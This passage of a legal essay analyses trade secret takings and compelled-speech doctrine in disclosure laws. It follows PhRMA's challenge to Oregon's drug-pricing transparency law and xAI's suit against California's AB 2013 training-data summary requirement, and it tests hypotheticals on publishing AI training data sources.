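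PhRMA's best answer was *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could not make raisin growers hand over 47 percent of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest. The Court said that selling a lawful product is not a special benefit that the government may "hold hostage." This supports the First Circuit's reasoning about cigarettes. Koh conceded that PhRMA's argument had some support, but replied that *Horne* was about the physical seizure of a crop. The justices had also distinguished laws that make companies disclose health and safety information before they may sell hazardous substances. That distinction would have helped Massachusetts more than it helps Oregon, because a cigarette additive may be a health hazard, while the reasons for a price increase are not health information.

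On economic impact, Koh admitted that publishing a secret that consists of a single fact may destroy its whole value. But Oregon might publish only part of a large compilation and leave most of its value intact. On the character of the government's action, she reasoned that the public's interest in a particular disclosure might clearly outweigh the company's interest in secrecy. PhRMA had to show that Oregon could never validly use its power to publish, and it could not. A company whose secret Oregon publishes could still sue and might have a stronger case.

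Judge Carlos Bea agreed that the takings claim failed, but only because Oregon's public interest exception was so old. A state that had just created such an exception could rely less on his reasoning.

Koh cites both *Corn Products* and *National Fertilizer* but not Kapczynski. Koh uses the old cases as evidence that Americans have not historically regarded access to highly regulated markets as a constitutional right, which makes it less reasonable for a drug company to count on secrecy. Kapczynski thinks the cases are enough to decide the question in every industry, without any *Penn Central* test. Oregon got the result Kapczynski would want, but the court did not adopt her rule. A company whose pricing secrets Oregon published would have no takings claim under her rule but might have one under Koh's opinion.

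### Compelled speech

The First Amendment poses a separate problem for disclosure laws. It protects a right not to speak, and a state cannot remedy a violation by paying compensation. When a law compels speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. It requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Commercial speech, at its core speech that proposes a sale, gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a law regulating it must directly advance a substantial government interest and not be more extensive than necessary. The test for required disclosures in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) is more lenient. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require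 "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

*Zauderer* comes close to the rational basis review that Kapczynski wants, but courts disagree about how broadly it applies. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied it to labels showing where meat came from, though the labels were not meant to prevent deception. In 1996 another appeals court blocked Vermont's labels for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because it held that consumers' concern was not enough to justify them. The Minnesota judges who upheld the lard law in 1892 had considered buyers' preferences a sufficient reason for labeling.

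The judges in the Oregon case disagreed about the requirement to report the factors behind a price increase. State regulations required a narrative explanation of "all major financial and nonfinancial factors." Koh treated the reports as commercial speech because they gave economic information about particular products for sale. She found that the law passed the *Central Hudson* test because it would give buyers information they could use in negotiations, so she did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied. Oregon's lawyers had told the court that a short list, such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return," would be enough.

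Bea thought Oregon could probably demand plain facts such as past prices and sales revenue, but not a company's reasons. Someone buying a Ford pickup, he wrote, does not expect the dealer to explain management's tariff forecasts or its guesses about competitors' prices. He would have applied strict scrutiny, and Oregon did not claim that this part of the law could survive it. During the appeal, Oregon made the narrative voluntary, but the statute still requires companies to report the factors.

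Bea's distinction fits the old labeling cases better than Koh's approach. South Carolina made fertilizer companies state what was in the bag without asking why they had chosen those ingredients. A law that stays close to what *Corn Products* called "the nature of the product" is safer under the First Amendment than one that requires a company to explain its reasoning.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

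PhRMA asked the Supreme Court on February 20, 2026, to review both parts of the decision. Kedem and colleagues argue that under the Ninth Circuit's ruling, drug companies can never bring a takings claim over their secrets, and that businesses in any regulated industry could face the same result. This overstates the ruling, because Koh wrote that expectations would vary with the secret and with the public interest at stake. But the concern is reasonable, because few companies could win a takings claim if every company that knows the law is in the position Monsanto was in after 1978.

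They also point out that the law covers any manufacturer whose drug "is sold" in Oregon, even if someone else sells it there. A company might therefore be unable to protect its secrets by staying out of the state, though Koh and Kapczynski both assume it can.

Oregon at first waived its right to respond. The docket in the Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026) shows that the Court requested a response on March 30, four days after Elon Musk's company xAI filed a brief as an outside party. According to Morgan, xAI warned in the brief that if Oregon's law stands, a state could make any business reveal whatever the state thinks might interest consumers.

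On June 22 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case, Law360 reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. Morgan says they do this for only about a dozen petitions a term and quotes an estimate that they hear 70 to 75 percent of those cases. The petition was still pending in September 2026, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker page *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*.

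## What the dispute means for algorithms and AI

Social media feeds are one of the first examples in Kapczynski's article. Companies such as Facebook and Twitter strongly influence what hundreds of millions of Americans read, but outsiders know little about how they promote, demote or ban posts, and the companies can change their rules daily. Outsiders know similarly little about how Google answers searches and chooses advertisements. Under Kapczynski's rule, a state could make Facebook explain how it ranks a newsfeed or decides which advertisements get priority. These examples fit the old labeling cases better than drug discounts or fracking chemicals do, because the ranking determines what a user gets from the service.

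She also wants disclosure for a political reason. Politicians often criticize companies for what they filter out, and as long as the design of a feed is secret, voters cannot tell whether a company has changed it to please the government.

According to Kapczynski, academics and commentators commonly assume that legislatures cannot require such disclosure because it would probably reveal trade secrets. The three pieces she cites are more cautious. Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll wrote in 2017 that proposals for full transparency "may be subject to trade secret or other concerns." Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst warned in 2019 that a federal bill might jeopardize trade secrets, and in 2021 Frederick Mostert and Alex Urbelis described the obstacles that trade secret law creates. Going by her summaries, none of these writers denies that a legislature could override the secret. But she worries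 that legislators who hear about these obstacles may drop a bill without finding out whether the obstacles are real.

### Whether disclosure would help

Kapczynski's rule determines who decides whether an algorithm must be published, and it applies whether or not publication would do any good. Most people cannot read source code. Even an engineer could not tell from the code alone why one post appeared above another, because the order also depends on data about the user. A list of ranking factors would be easier to understand, but spammers could use it to push their posts up the feed. Under rational basis review, judges would leave these problems to the legislature.

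Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine the worry that people will game systems that make decisions about them, such as which job applicants to interview or who gets a loan. In their view, anyone who runs such a system is partly acting on the public's behalf and may put private interests first. When a company says it needs secrecy to prevent gaming or stop competitors copying the system, the claim may be true, or the company may be hiding a bad system. They define gaming narrowly, so a loan applicant who learns that paying off debts helps, and then pays them off, is not gaming the system.

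They would start with error rates, which a company can publish without revealing how its system works. If a lender's system wrongly turned down one group much more often than another, regulators would presume that the public needed to know more, and the lender would have to justify the pattern. How much the lender then had to disclose, and to whom, would depend on the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure. They expect that companies can usually describe their training data and main design choices without harming innovation. Kapczynski's rule requires no such balancing, but a legislature with the power she describes could use their method to decide what to ask for.

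Christopher Morten, who wrote with Kapczynski in 2021 that the FDA can and should disclose confidential data on drugs and vaccines, favors controlled release by regulators. An agency would hold the secret and share it with people such as researchers and journalists who agreed not to use it commercially. Competitors would not get it, so a company would have a weaker takings claim. This might suit source code, which only specialists can use. But the agency would need the power to collect the code and the staff to vet applicants, and a researcher who has promised confidentiality may be unable to show voters the evidence. A state could publish an explanation of the ranking and allow controlled access to the code.

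Buccafusco and colleagues adopt only part of Kapczynski's position, since they still think that secrecy encourages investment.

### California's training data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their systems. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics a summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the data sets, the number and kinds of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also say when they collected the data, whether and why they cleaned them, and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

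The law covers systems released to Californians since January 1, 2022, including free ones. It exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defense. It sets no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

The legislature did not define "high-level." OpenAI listed broad categories, such as public material, synthetic data, and data from partners and users, and said it began collecting around 2018. xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a similarly general summary the next day. xAI says California might demand more detail.

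In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its data sets and in its methods of cleaning them. It argues that a model trained on data its rivals lack can do things their models cannot. For example, many developers of legal models might use material from courts' websites, but a developer that had also assembled a private collection of briefs would have an advantage. Competitors who learned about the collection would try to get the same material.

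The company makes two takings claims. The bolder one is that AB 2013 is a per se taking, which courts find without weighing factors, as when the government seizes land. Like Epstein, the company reasons that a law that ends the right to exclude others takes the whole property. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no one who has won a trade secret case this way. But according to Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, one judge in *Reilly*, the Massachusetts cigarette case, came close to accepting the argument. That judge thought publishing a secret destroyed the property completely. The other judge in the two-judge majority relied on the Penn Central test.

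xAI's other claim uses the Penn Central test. xAI began developing its models in spring 2023, and legislators did not introduce AB 2013 until January 2024, so the company says it had no warning. It also says the law would help competitors, because consumers judge a chatbot by its answers and could not make sense of information about data sets. It distinguishes the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Stolfi*, about Oregon's drug prices, on the ground that Oregon weighs the public interest in each secret before publishing it. Under AB 2013, a company cannot mark anything as confidential. This is a fair distinction, because the Oregon law survived partly on the assumption that officials would sometimes have good reason to publish a particular secret.

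Hattingh answers that AI regulation was just beginning in 2023, so a company could not reasonably assume that none would follow. xAI also overlooks ways readers could use the summaries. The dates of the data help show where a model's knowledge is out of date, and the sources help researchers check whether a model had already seen the questions on a test it passed.

Hattingh also argues, much as Kapczynski does, that a state may make disclosure a condition of entering its market. He concedes that this argument works less well for models released since 2022, because their developers have already entered the market and cannot undo that. The fertilizer companies of 1937, by contrast, could still decide not to sell the stock they had made before South Carolina changed its law.

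Neither side has relied much on that history. xAI names fertilizers first in its list of products that companies developed with the help of trade secrets, but it does not cite *National Fertilizer*, in which the Supreme Court let a state publish secret fertilizer formulas. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups call AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label." But they argue only about free speech and cite neither Kapczynski nor the old decisions on ingredient labels.

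### The ruling and the appeal

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused to block the law while the case went on. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that data sets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had mostly described what AI companies do in general. xAI had admitted that many companies use overlapping data, and had not alleged that its own data sets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

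Bernal therefore did not decide whether publishing a genuine secret would be a taking. A company cannot reveal its secrets in a public complaint, but judges often let parties file such details under seal, so xAI or another developer could bring a stronger case later.

xAI did better on free speech. It wanted strict scrutiny, but PPC Land reports that Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. Under the more lenient test for commercial speech, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which was not enough for an injunction. He left open whether California was asking for more than it needed.

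xAI had relied on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on their terms of service and content moderation. That decision is a serious problem for Kapczynski's newsfeed example, and it came two years after her article. A state would be safer asking whether comments count for more than likes in a ranking than asking how a company defines hate speech, because the second question calls for an opinion on a disputed subject.

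xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied that the company still had not identified a single trade secret that it would have to publish. xAI answered that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's own brief for California, which asks for relaxed review of any law that gives people accurate information about commercial products. Under such a standard, the First Amendment would leave states much of the freedom that Kapczynski wants them to have.

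The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Kapczynski would limit it to information about the nature of the product, although she sometimes stretches that phrase. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by November 28. The trial court has paused the case, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law for now, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo similar laws across the country.

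### Musser's warning

Musser expects more of these lawsuits even if xAI loses. AI companies depend on trade secrets more than most businesses, because other kinds of intellectual property protect their work poorly. Much of their progress comes from better data, more computing power and know-how, which are hard to patent. Copyright does not seem to cover a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because no human writes them. Disclosure can also make a model easier to attack. Someone who knows how a company collects its data can plant false material online for the company to collect.

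Legislators like disclosure because they have trouble agreeing on anything stricter. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that a program for predicting reoffending was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as future offenders than white ones. Computer scientists then showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, no algorithm can meet several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. That made it hard to agree on a law requiring fair algorithms, so lawmakers turned to bills about disclosure. Similarly, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made AI developers liable for catastrophic harm, and the state then passed SB 53, which requires them to disclose information about their safety testing.

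Musser thinks most current proposals are too general to threaten trade secrets. He makes four suggestions for more detailed ones. One is that legislators could rely less on disclosure and more on performance standards and liability, although this would revive the disagreements that made disclosure attractive. Another is that legislators who offer companies a benefit, such as a license, in exchange for information could refuse to promise secrecy. Scholars disagree about whether that refusal is enough to defeat a takings claim, and it would not help a law like AB 2013, which offers no license.

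Musser considers a procedure for compensation perhaps the most important step. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent pesticide companies to arbitration before they could go to court. A similar system would make judges less likely to strike down a whole disclosure law. Under Kapczynski's rule, the state would owe nothing, so the system would be unnecessary. It could also be very expensive if arbitrators accepted AI companies' estimates of what their secrets are worth. Finally, Musser advises states to prepare to defend their laws in court, where they could argue that governments have more freedom in emergencies and in matters of public health. Those arguments apply better to safety testing than to a list of data sets.

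### A detailed list of training data

Suppose a state orders every company that offers a chatbot to its residents to publish a full list of its training data sources. The list must include each website, book collection and purchased archive, and how much of the data came from each. Suppose also that one company can prove, as xAI did not, that it spent two years finding medical archives no competitor uses, that it has guarded the list carefully, and that its chatbot answers medical questions better as a result.

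Under Kapczynski's rule, the state wins without having to prove that the chatbot has harmed anyone. The list tells users what went into the chatbot, much as South Carolina's tags told farmers what went into their fertilizer. A patient might reasonably want to know whether the chatbot learned medicine from journals or from internet forums. Other users might object to a chatbot trained on books without the writers' consent, and the Minnesota judges of 1892 considered dislike of an ingredient reason enough for a label. The company would get no compensation, though it could keep its list secret by staying out of the state.

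Kapczynski's cases would help the state less if it went further. South Carolina did not make companies reveal how they mixed and cured fertilizer, so the chatbot company could argue that it need not reveal how it filters the archives. The cases would also be hard to apply to a chatbot that the company has already withdrawn, because there is no longer a sale on which the state could impose a condition.

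The state also wins under the narrow reading of *Monsanto*, in which a taking requires an express promise of secrecy. The company never gave the state its list, and the state never promised to keep it secret. The company would cite the state's trade secret law, as xAI does, but that law mainly protects companies from people who steal secrets or break a confidence. The Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that even the federal Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee confidentiality.

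The answer could change if the state had first collected the list in confidence. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish and keeps those secrets out of the state's public reports. A state that received secrets on such terms and later published them might have to pay compensation. Legislators who start with confidential reporting because it seems safer may therefore make public disclosure more expensive later.

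Under *Reilly*, the company probably wins. On the view that publication destroys a secret, the company wins once it proves that it has one. Under the Penn Central test, the company would argue that the state is taking something valuable and offering in return only permission to keep selling a legal product. xAI quotes a passage from *Reilly* that requires a state to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys a valuable secret, which Massachusetts could not do even for cigarettes.

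The state's best reply is that the list is only part of what makes the chatbot good. Competitors who read it would still have to license the archives and work out how to use them, and they couldn't get the archives if the company had exclusive contracts. Also, *Reilly* binds federal courts only in the First Circuit, which includes Massachusetts. In California or Oregon, judges would follow *Stolfi*, weigh the *Penn Central* factors, and be more sympathetic to the state.

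### Models that never go on sale

Kapczynski's rule does not seem to reach a model that a company builds and uses only for its own work, such as writing software or running experiments. She justifies disclosure on the ground that a company can keep its secrets by staying out of the market, and this company has not put its model on the market. The model resembles the secret machinery in Joseph Peabody's jute factory, and even in the syrup case, Pitney said that manufacturers could keep their processes secret. AB 2013 is similarly limited to systems that are publicly available to Californians.

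Software can be part of a service even if it never leaves the company's computers. Facebook's ranking algorithm never does, but users see its results every time they open the app. A program that a bank uses to decide who gets a loan is part of the bank's service for the same reason.

The harder case is a private model that generates training data for a public chatbot. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether they used synthetic data, so a state could argue that the private model is one of the chatbot's ingredients, while the company would call it machinery. The old cases, including the 1919 corn syrup case, do not settle this because they did not involve machinery that produced an ingredient. A court might reasonably let the state ask where the synthetic data came from and what it contains, but not how the private model works.

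If a state wants information about an AI model that a company uses only internally, because the model might be dangerous, it would have to rely on its power to protect health and safety and explain the danger. The people at risk might have no dealings with the company, like people who live near a fracking well.
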